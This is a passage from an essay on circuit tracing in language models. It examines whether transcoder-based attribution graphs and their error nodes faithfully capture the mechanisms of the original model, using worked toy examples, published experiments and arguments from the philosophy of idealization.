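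### What the scores hide

Taking absolute values discards cancellation. If a feature receives +5 and −5 from two other features and +1 from an error node, the error's share is 1/11, so the target looks 91% explained. But the two features cancel, and the error node supplies the entire net input of 1. Absolute values can also overstate the contribution of errors. If two error nodes supply +3 and −3 and a feature supplies +1, the errors have a share of 6/7 but no net effect on the total. Setting negative edges to zero changes these shares but doesn't solve the problem.

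Positive and negative edges from error nodes partly cancel in real graphs. In the published graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues list ten error nodes among the inputs of a feature labelled "discussing basketball". Three have positive edges totalling 0.043, and seven have negative edges totalling −0.093. Together, they lower the feature's input by 0.050. The scores use the sum of the absolute values, which is 0.136.

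Normalizing the edges discards their scale. Suppose an output logit gets 0.04 from features and 0.01 from error in one graph, and 12 and 3 in another. The error's share is 20% in both. If the other logits stay the same, removing the error lowers the token's odds by about 1% in the first graph and by a factor of 20 in the second. To tell whether the error could have changed the answer, a reader has to look at the edges before normalization.

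Influence is also calculated rather than measured, and the calculation treats a feature's response as proportional to its input. In fact, a feature activates only when its input exceeds a threshold. Consider a feature with a preactivation of 1.0, of which 0.2 comes from error. If its threshold is 0.9, removing the error switches the feature off, but if its threshold is 0.1, the feature keeps 80% of its activation. The influence scores are the same in both cases.

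Influence still has some predictive value. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. But the most influential features don't necessarily control the answer, even if influence ranks single features well. Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Austin" to questions about the capitals of the 49 other states by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 states when they used automatically grouped features, but for only 6 when they chose features solely for their high influence, although the amplified features had more total influence in the Dallas graph in the second case.

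Amplifying the 21 features that a person had grouped worked for 38 states, almost as many as with the automatic groups, although those 21 features gave a replacement score of only 0.30. These interventions are strong, since they amplify features twentyfold by default, and the suppressed features came from the automatic method in both cases. Still, the comparison suggests that a small part of a graph can redirect an answer while leaving most of the influence on that answer unexplained.

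A high score doesn't make a graph readable or complete. The graph of raw neurons described earlier has a replacement score of 1.0, and a graph of the attention-only model would have the same score.

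## Whether a small error means the right mechanism

Error nodes measure how far a transcoder's output is from the MLP's, but not whether the transcoder computes its output in the same way. Suppose two signals in an MLP's input always rise and fall together in ordinary text, and the MLP uses only one of them. A transcoder that uses the other can have no reconstruction error. Its graph would trace the output to the wrong cause, and the mistake would show up only when one signal changed without the other.

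Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the MLP's, and go badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the replacement's reactions to perturbations match the original model's. A perturbation here is a deliberate change to the model's internal activations, such as switching a feature off.

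### When the features change and the error stays fixed

In the earlier two-dimensional example, an MLP's output was (3, 1), one feature reconstructed it as (2.4, 0.4), and a later feature reading along (1, 0.5) received 3.5. Suppose a researcher weakens something earlier in the network, changing the MLP's input so that its one active feature fires at half strength. The reconstruction falls to (1.2, 0.2). The local replacement model adds the old error and predicts an output of (1.8, 0.8).

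The original model runs its MLP again on the changed input, with no stored error to add. We assume the MLP now outputs (1.5, 0.4).

| | Before | After, as the graph predicts | After, in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | (2.4, 0.4) | (1.2, 0.2) | (1.2, 0.2) |
| Error | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| MLP output | (3, 1) | (1.8, 0.8) | (1.5, 0.4) |
| Later feature's input | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

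The graph predicts that the later feature's input will fall by 1.3, but it falls by 1.8. If that feature has a threshold of 2, the graph predicts that it stays on when the original model would switch it off, and predictions about everything after it become less accurate too.

Since $y = \hat{y} + e$ both before and after the perturbation, the changes obey

$$\Delta y = \Delta\hat{y} + \Delta e$$

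The local replacement model sets $\Delta e$ to zero, so its mistake about this MLP's output is exactly $\Delta e$, the change in the true error. An error node gives the size of $e$ on one unperturbed run, which puts no limit on $\Delta e$. An error of zero on that run could grow when the input changes and make the prediction badly wrong, while a large error that stayed the same would not affect the prediction.

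For a small change $\Delta x$ in the input of a per-layer transcoder (PLT),

$$\Delta e \approx (J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}})\,\Delta x$$

Each $J$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each input number. Two functions can have the same value at a point but different Jacobians there, just as two curves can cross with different slopes.

### Direct edges pass almost automatically

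Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by changing features in the original model, mostly with a procedure they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, change a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs in that range, hold those outputs at the changed values, and let the model run normally from there.

Suppose a researcher uses this procedure to halve the feature in the example directly, instead of weakening something before it, and inserts the output (1.8, 0.8) by hand. A later feature that reads this output receives 2.2, exactly as the graph predicts, whatever the MLP would have done. The edge and the intervention use the same decoder, frozen attention and encoder, so their results can hardly differ. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed when the patched range ends at the target feature's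 layer.

Only the indirect effects of an intervention can be evidence against the graph. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C making some word more likely. Inhibiting A automatically lowers B. Whether C also falls and the word becomes less likely depends on how the original MLPs respond to the changed input, so a researcher who checks only B learns almost nothing about the model.

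Ameisen and colleagues tested how suppressing some features affects others in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "calc: 36+59=". When they suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the features that compute the last digit of the sum also weakened, while those for its approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. When they suppressed the features for the 9, the model answered 91. The same reasoning would have given 92, from 6 plus 6, and they warn readers not to make too much of such numerology. The graph correctly separated the last-digit and approximate-size pathways, but it didn't provide a reliable way to predict the new answer.

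### How closely the two models react

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how much later features changed. They patched each feature's own layer and the next two. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another, according to the graph, and the measured effect was 0.72. In the examples they plot, relatively few pairs had a strong influence but no effect, or the reverse.

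This is good evidence that influence helps to identify which features affect which others. It doesn't show that the graph gets the direction of those effects right, because influence has no sign and was compared with the absolute size of each change. Direct edges also contribute to influence, so part of the correlation probably comes from effects that the procedure nearly guarantees.

They also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same perturbation at one token position in the original model and the replacement, with attention frozen in both, and subtracted the activations from an unperturbed run to get the change in each. One layer after the perturbation, the two change vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

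A little geometry makes these numbers easier to interpret. If the predicted change is $r$ times as long as the true one and the angle between them is $\theta$, the squared error as a share of the true change's squared length is

$$1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta$$

With $\cos\theta = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, this comes to 0.4. Both figures therefore fit a prediction that has the right length (or 60% of it) but points about 37 degrees away from the truth. Such a prediction is usable for a later feature that reads roughly along the true change, but unreliable for one that reads at a large angle to it. Both figures are averages, so individual predictions will be better or worse.

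The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the predicted change gradually becomes less accurate, while its length can become catastrophically wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the frozen normalization, which still divides by the residual stream's size from before the perturbation.

The largest dictionaries had the smallest reconstruction errors, but they did slightly worse on direction and had more trouble with length. Although the difference in direction is small, it counts somewhat against the hope that shrinking the error nodes will make the graph's mechanisms more accurate.

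The figures also depend on the kind of perturbation. Random directions may point where activations rarely vary, and the replacement is especially sensitive to changes along a feature's encoder direction. Ameisen and colleagues consider changes to earlier features the most realistic test. Across the layers and perturbations they chose, the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model had cosines of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 at the next layer. PLTs had similar cosines and lower normalized error one layer after the perturbation, but the error built up slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

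Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their case studies, in which interventions usually had the expected effects. But the case studies are much less demanding tests. In them, the researchers perturb whole groups of features, check whether other groups and the output go up or down, and typically report the layer range with the largest effect. To change an answer, they often have to set features to negative multiples of their normal values. A graph can pass these tests and still be wrong about how much one feature affects another several layers later.

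### A feature that memorizes one input

Transcoders can diverge from a model even on a very simple task. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a model that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It uses two neurons per number and the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

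A transcoder trained on this model normally finds the same neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that fires on $p$ and outputs $p$. The original model has no such feature and treats $p$ like any other list.

Suppose the memorizing feature's activation is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. On $p$ it equals 1, and the feature writes (1, 1, 1) to the first three outputs, which is correct. If $x_1$ drops to 0.5, the model outputs (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature's activation falls to 0.5, so the transcoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) unless other features turn on. The reconstruction error on $p$ is zero, but the graph would show the second output depending on the first input, which it doesn't in the model.

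The sparsity penalty encourages the memorizing feature because it lets the transcoder use one active feature on $p$ instead of three. Olah found that memorization depended on the number of times the input was repeated multiplied by the strength of the penalty. Language models train on plenty of repeated text, such as licences and legal notices, so these conditions are not unusual. But a language model may well memorize such text itself, and then a memorizing feature is faithful to the model. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it.

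### Two steps rewritten as one

In a CLT, a feature can also write to later layers, which makes another kind of shortcut possible. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates it in a small network whose true circuit is known because the researchers set the weights by hand. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer computes

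$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad u_4 = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One of $u_1$ and $u_2$ equals 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ, and likewise for the other pair. The second layer then combines the results:

$$v = \text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4 - 1)$$

With enough pressure towards sparsity, a CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, activating on combinations of inputs and writing the second layer's output directly. The CLT therefore replaced a two-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits. PLTs trained on the same network kept the second step.

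The input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$ illustrates the incentive. Copying the network's own steps takes three active features, for $u_1$, $u_3$ and $v$. But the single feature $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ equals 1 on this input and 0 on the other fifteen, and it can write all three values. Writing to more layers adds little to the penalty, because the penalty depends on the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors. Unit vectors written to $N$ layers have a joint length of $\sqrt{N}$ rather than $N$, and the tanh in the penalty flattens the increase further.

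Suppose a researcher sets $u_1$ to $u_4$ to zero between the layers. In the original network, $v$ drops from 1 to 0. The replacement's answer stays the same, because the lookup feature read the inputs before the change and has already written $v = 1$. The graph is therefore wrong about where the answer comes from, even though the error nodes are zero and the replacement score is 1.0 on all 16 inputs. Unusual inputs can also expose the difference. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network outputs 1, but a lookup table built from four features like the one above outputs 0.

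A lookup table is unusually attractive when there are only 16 inputs. No transcoder could hold a separate feature for every text a language model might process, so the toy network shows that the incentive exists but not how often transcoders end up with lookup tables in practice.

The evidence from language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while comparably trained PLTs had fairly even counts across layers. In CLT graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the most likely output came from features in the first two layers, while in PLT graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but a faithful CLT would also move some activity to earlier layers, because it is designed to merge repeated features.

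The PLT and CLT graphs differ on a passage from the MIT software licence, where Gemma-2-2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The PLT graph includes features for any form of "sell" and more general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" and caused a similar change of verb form in an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, so that graph suggests the model simply recites the text. The interventions are a reason to prefer the PLT's account here, but nobody knows the true circuit, and the PLT may have introduced steps that the model doesn't use.

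Ameisen and colleagues noticed something similar in the analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph leaves out this mutual reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues say that if it also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful in this respect.

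### Comparing slopes in real transcoders

We can look for such differences without knowing the true circuit by comparing Jacobians. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures Jacobian alignment, the cosine between two Jacobians, each treated as one long list of numbers. In the absolute-value example, restricted to the first three numbers, the model's Jacobian at $p$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorizing feature's Jacobian is all ones. Their alignment is $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3)$, or about 0.58, although the outputs are identical.

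For a published PLT on Gemma 3 4B, the alignment with the real MLP was only about 0.3. Almost all of it came from features that each closely copy a single neuron. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, which requires no training, did as well as the full transcoder or better.

Olah argues that a good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly, so a low alignment is hard to interpret on its own. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, activating it makes the MLP slightly sensitive to those other things. A transcoder with one clean feature for the concept would rightly leave out that sensitivity. But this doesn't readily explain why the alignment comes almost entirely from copied neurons. If the other features captured real computations spread over several neurons, one would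 expect them to contribute more.

In the same paper, replacing MLPs with their most active neurons and a trained linear correction kept the model's outputs closer to the original's than replacing them with transcoders did. The reconstruction error was nevertheless much higher, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to matter little for the output.

The paper reports that CLT features that write more across layers tend to resemble single neurons less. It takes this as a tentative sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The pattern could equally mean that those features combine the computations of neurons in several layers, as CLT features are supposed to do. All the alignment results concern small changes around ordinary activations, and the paper doesn't test how transcoders respond to larger interventions.

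### The case for trusting the replacement

Ameisen and colleagues hope that two aspects of training limit the danger. They train on a broad range of text, which makes it less likely that two signals always occur together. They also require the CLT to match the activations of every layer, not just the model's final output. Olah compares this second requirement to one on sorting algorithms. Many different algorithms sort a list correctly, but if two have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm.

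This is a good reason to expect less divergence than in a substitute trained only on final answers. It applies more strongly to PLTs than to CLTs, because a CLT feature can produce a later layer's output without going through the steps between. In the Boolean example, the CLT matched every layer exactly and still skipped a step. Ameisen and colleagues don't claim that a small error guarantees the right mechanism, and they rely on interventions to check the mechanisms afterwards.

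Such checks are partly independent of the transcoder because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the researcher manipulates the transcoder's features but reads the effect from the original model's output. If the transcoder misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that don't appear. Successful checks are persuasive evidence for the effects tested, provided those effects go beyond direct edges, but they lend less support to the rest of the graph.

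Even when an explanation passes every intervention test, several mechanisms may remain possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute whether two inputs differ. An exhaustive search found 85 subnetworks that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They then tested two candidate algorithms by matching the steps of each to groups of neurons and intervening on the matched steps and neurons. Both algorithms agreed perfectly with the network, and there were 159 ways to match them to its neurons.

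Networks trained on several tasks at once allowed fewer explanations, so the problem may be milder in models that have to use their neurons more efficiently. Méloux and colleagues also discuss accepting an explanation that predicts and controls behaviour well enough, even if it isn't unique. In circuit tracing, that would justify using a well-tested graph to predict the effects of further interventions of the same kind, but not claiming that the model takes exactly the steps in the graph.

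### Training for faithfulness

Olah tried to remove the memorizing feature by adding the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

The mismatch between the two Jacobians is the sum of the squared differences between all their entries. Calculating it in full would take far too much computation for a large model, but multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results gives an efficient estimate. In the toy model, the memorizing feature disappeared, but the features for the first three numbers were slightly distorted.

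A transcoder might satisfy the new term without becoming more faithful. Olah describes features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to some sparsity penalties, but their steep slopes still alter the Jacobian. The tanh penalty makes this harder because it comes closer to counting active features.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* starts training with each feature's encoder set to the direction of a real neuron, plus a little noise. In a dictionary of about 256,000 features, the share whose encoders clearly resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. Whether the transcoder also reacts like the MLP would need a separate test. For CLTs, the Boolean study suggests penalizing each layer a feature writes to separately, so that shortcuts would no longer get a smaller penalty. The researchers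 had not tried this when they proposed it.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains sparse transcoders to make a base model imitate the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With about 10 active features, the adapted model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 9.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the unmodified base model. The paper also tested whether the two models' layers could work together by replacing only some of the reasoning model's layers with adapted ones. When training omitted a term called the bridging loss, the internal activations still had a low error, but the outputs diverged much more when the layers were mixed. Swapping layers is a coarser test than perturbing individual features, so the bridging loss may not make attribution graphs more faithful.

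## Whether the replacement model is a controlled Galilean idealization

The case for answering yes has four premises:

1. The sparse rewrite is a deliberate simplification that makes the model's computation tractable.
2. Error nodes state the distortion that the rewrite introduces.
3. Researchers can reduce this distortion, and reducing it brings the rewrite closer to the model's mechanism.
4. The conclusions that researchers draw from attribution graphs survive the reduction.

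If all four premises are true, the replacement model meets McMullin's criteria for a Galilean idealization, and researchers can say how far to trust it. Each premise faces a serious objection, and some of the replies are stronger than others.

### Simplification or hypothesis

Ameisen and colleagues knowingly accept some error in exchange for more interpretable parts, so for them the rewrite is clearly a deliberate simplification.

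Other researchers take features to be real parts of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists had to posit before they could discover them. They don't commit to the particular kind of feature that sparse autoencoders look for. But someone who does believe that networks consist of sparse features is testing that hypothesis when she trains a transcoder, and for her the error is evidence against it. Bohr, by contrast, treated the nucleus as stationary without believing that it was, so its motion was not evidence against anything he believed.

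She can reply that a small dictionary lacks many of the model's features, so we should expect some error even if the hypothesis is true. If she is right, the error should keep shrinking as dictionaries grow, and separate training runs should find the same features. But the nonlinear part of the error that Engels and colleagues measured in SAEs hardly shrank in the layers they studied most closely, and separate runs often find different features.

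The two attitudes support different conclusions from the same graph. On the Dallas prompt, someone who treats the transcoder as an idealization can use its "Texas" feature to predict how the original model will respond to a change in that feature's direction. She can't conclude that the original model contains a unit for Texas, because she no longer claims that the replacement model's parts are the original model's parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis to test against evidence from neighbouring levels of description.

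*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) allows explanatory models to be inaccurate but requires them to denote the facts they model. Some transcoder features easily meet this requirement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined 13 published transcoders and found features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. These features made up a minority of each dictionary but around half or more of the feature activity in late layers. It is harder to say what the remaining features denote in the underlying model.

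### Distortions without an error node

Error nodes do not record the effects of frozen attention, coarse labels or pruning. They also don't record whether the replacement model reaches the right output by a different mechanism, or changes in which features are active. Predictions from an attribution graph assume the original set of active features, even when an intervention would switch others on.

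*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* measured how often this matters in five public pairs of SAEs, each pair at adjacent layers of a small Pythia model. These are TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest feature values and set the rest to zero. Zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that turned on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature values, on average.

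For a pair of SAEs with ordinary ReLU features, whose values rise continuously from zero, the corresponding share was only 5%. JumpReLU features jump when they cross their thresholds, so Anthropic's transcoders may have the same problem as TopK SAEs, but the experiments didn't include JumpReLU.

Researchers also interpret smaller circuits than the ones they score. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpret have a faithfulness of 0.21, so these circuits alone recover only about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb form.

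A defender can reply that a modeller doesn't have to state every distortion in the same place. Bohr stated in words that his nucleus was at rest, and Ameisen and colleagues likewise describe frozen attention and pruning as steps of their method. This reply largely succeeds, because the description of the method covers most of the distortions and the error nodes also measure one of them.

But physicists could also calculate the error from Bohr's assumption, using the ratio of the electron's mass to the nucleus's, about 1 to 1,836. Circuit tracing has no comparable ratio for estimating the error from freezing attention. And a reader can't tell which edges of a particular graph are wrong from a general warning that a transcoder may use the wrong mechanism.

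### Adding the error back, or building a better dictionary

Adding the reconstruction error back restores the original model's numbers without explaining them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a way to describe the problem in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). Following the physicist David Deutsch, they prefer explanations that are hard to vary. They score an explanation $E$ by

$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

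where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score.

The error nodes make the match exact but add a lot of complexity. The correction can take 286 vectors of more than 2,000 numbers each for the Dallas prompt alone, or over half a million numbers, whereas Sommerfeld corrected all of Bohr's energy levels with a single constant. The correction is also easy to vary, because the match stays exact under any change of dictionary.

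The defender can answer that error nodes keep each layer's input correct and mark where the explanation stops, without being part of the explanation themselves. That is a good reason to include them, but in giving it the defender concedes that adding the error back doesn't de-idealize the model, so only better transcoders can reduce the distortion.

Larger dictionaries do leave smaller errors, but it is less clear that they are more faithful. In the tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the largest ones predicted the direction of the model's reactions slightly less accurately than smaller ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also tested whether larger dictionaries find more reproducible features. It trained pairs of TopK transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their random seed, and the researchers counted the features in one run that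 had a close match in the other:

| Features in the dictionary | Features with a match | Share of the dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

Enlarging the dictionary from 256,000 features to a million added only about 1,600 reproducible ones. The layer has 20,480 neurons if we count positive and negative activations separately, and even the largest dictionary had only slightly more reproducible features than that. At most widths, more than half of the reproducible features were near-copies of single neurons.

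These results may not apply fully to Anthropic's transcoders. They come from one layer and from TopK training, and the paper reports that JumpReLU transcoders have a substantial number of reproducible features that don't match any neuron. Two training runs can also divide the same content differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), individual SAE features varied with the seed but, as Hu and colleagues summarize it, the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. That would make the rewrite more trustworthy as a whole than in its individual features, which an attribution graph uses as nodes.

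Correcting a single distortion can make predictions worse. The Pythia study tried to correct for the fixed set of active features by predicting changes in the scores that determine which features are active, then reselecting them. On one pair of SAEs, however, this correction improved predictions, reducing the median error in the next layer's predicted feature changes from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

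The study then used the corrected values to predict how 4,893 interventions would change the model's preference for the right verb form. The average error rose from 0.146 to 0.285 logits, worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change. The test kept the reconstruction error fixed, but in the real model it changes along with the features and cancels part of their effect. The uncorrected predictions, which ignored both changes, were more accurate than the corrected ones, which ignored only the change in reconstruction error. Knuuttila and Morgan warn of such dependence between a restored factor and those already in the model. Researchers could try to correct both at once, but they can't assume that each separate correction brings them closer to the mechanism.

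### Would the same circuit come back?

Luo and Chua cite the philosopher John Earman's principle that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. Nobody can remove all the idealizations from circuit tracing, but researchers can vary them. A direct test would be to trace the same prompts in one model with dictionaries of several sizes, seeds and designs, and compare the steps that each graph suggests. Published comparisons cover parts of this test.

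On dictionary size, *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) looked for the features of a small SAE in larger ones, using a transformer trained on molecules. In early layers, over 80% of the features had a nearly exact match. Elsewhere the figure fell to 55–65%. This is encouraging, but two dictionaries can share features even if the connections between those features differ.

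The Pythia study did compare connections. It trained SAEs with different seeds and tried to reconstruct one seed's graph of effects between two adjacent layers from another's. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than a graph with no effects. Pairing each feature with at most one counterpart scored 0.22, while allowing each feature to correspond to a combination of features scored 0.57.

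The score rose to 0.85 when the study considered only the features active in the first seed's graph, but fell to 0.47 when the second graph could use only its own active features, as published graphs do. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Much of the structure is therefore present in both dictionaries, but the visible graph depends heavily on which features narrowly pass the cutoff.

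*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored graphs from four transcoder architectures on the same 100 prompts. Its own design scored 0.04 higher than a per-layer alternative on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness. These scores don't measure whether the graphs agree, since two graphs with the same score can contain different steps. When *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* compared the steps on the MIT licence, the per-layer graph suggested a rule about verb forms and the cross-layer graph suggested recitation.

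Explanations can conflict even for much simpler tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two apparently valid analyses of the same model on the same algorithmic task. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one mechanism, and Stander and colleagues proposed another that is incompatible with it.

We can reply that these comparisons are often too fine-grained. "The model works out the state before the capital" could be true even if no two dictionaries share a Texas feature. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm a circuit implements can stay fairly constant across training and model size while its components change. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports something similar for networks that solve physics equations. Features from different SAE seeds matched poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but when the networks themselves were retrained, a measure of how localized the causal effects were remained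 stable. This evidence supports looking for agreement at the level of the algorithm, but doesn't show that any particular attribution graph has it.

Luo and Chua's weaker check is whether models built on different assumptions agree. Here, that would mean comparing graphs made with cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and neurons. The more independent the methods are, the stronger the check. Both kinds of transcoder use learned dictionaries and sparsity constraints, which could explain any agreement between them. Graphs of neurons need no dictionary, so they are the most useful comparison. But all three methods freeze attention, so even perfect agreement wouldn't justify a conclusion that depends on how attention patterns arise.

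### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of neurons, which need no error term, can be as sparse as circuits of SAE features. Unlike earlier comparisons, theirs uses the activations of the neurons inside the MLP as the baseline, rather than the MLP's output, and ranks neurons with RelP. This method freezes attention patterns, normalization and part of each neuron's nonlinearity, and needs only one backward pass.

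They tested this on the subject–verb agreement task of Marks and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence types, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuit on 40 others. Switching from MLP outputs to neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and replacing only those neurons with their average activations removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form.

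This matched SAEs trained on MLP outputs, although the SAEs had some advantage because their error terms could be nodes in the circuit. The comparison didn't include cross-layer transcoders.

Arora and colleagues then traced 50 questions about state capitals in the chat version of the model. For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Anthropic's graph, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". On most of the 50 questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

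The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin has appeared both in graphs made from transcoder features and in graphs made from neurons. This is good support for the route, but it would be stronger if both kinds of graph came from the same model and if the researchers hadn't already known from Anthropic's work which groups to look for.

Part of the residue reappears as neurons that are unnamed or left out. On the Dallas question, 234 of the 257 influential neurons lie outside the named groups. The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand and dropped those below an influence threshold. On the grammar task, a circuit with over 80% faithfulness needed about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

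An unexplained neuron is still more useful than an error node. It has incoming edges, so researchers can trace what caused it to fire. They can also look at the other texts that activate it and change it directly in the original model.

Transcoders do make some things easier to read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that neurons' strongest activations were about as interpretable as those of transcoder features, but their weaker activations were less so. It also looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to a text containing the phrase, while the best neuron almost never did. The paper leaves open how far the original model represents the additional concepts that transcoders find. If it doesn't, some of a transcoder's readability may come from the dictionary rather than the model.

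Researchers can also avoid the error term by changing the model. Arora and colleagues mention weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues (2025) train from the start to have sparse circuits. Researchers can then study the model's own parts, with no substitute to correct. But the resulting circuits belong to the specially trained model. To explain an ordinary model with them, they would have to show that the two models work alike, and any difference would be a new kind of error.

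### When a false model explains and when it deceives

Some philosophers defend explanatory models of AI systems using a weaker standard than McMullin's. Will Fleisher (2022) considers the objection that explanations produced after the fact are mere rationalizations. He answers that idealized models can provide understanding without perfect fidelity or an algorithm similar to the original's.

This defence is of limited help to circuit tracing. A transcoder with a different algorithm could still help people understand which parts of a prompt matter to the model. But researchers usually read an attribution graph as a series of steps the model takes, and in doing so they claim that the transcoder's algorithm is similar to the model's.

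*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a related distinction. People can understand a domain to some degree by grasping connections within it, even without an explanation. On stricter accounts, explanatory understanding requires knowing how something actually works, not just how it could work. By that standard, an untested attribution graph shows only how the model could have reached its answer.

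Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask for more than matching outputs. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate activations at each layer match the model's. Even an explanation that is faithful in this sense can describe the wrong mechanism, as one did for the small Boolean network.

Emily Sullivan asks in *SIDEs* (2024) what separates a successful idealization from a deceptive explanation, given that both contain falsehoods. One of her examples is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms spread much further. The modellers later dropped the 5-kilometre limit because it put too much of the blame on farms.

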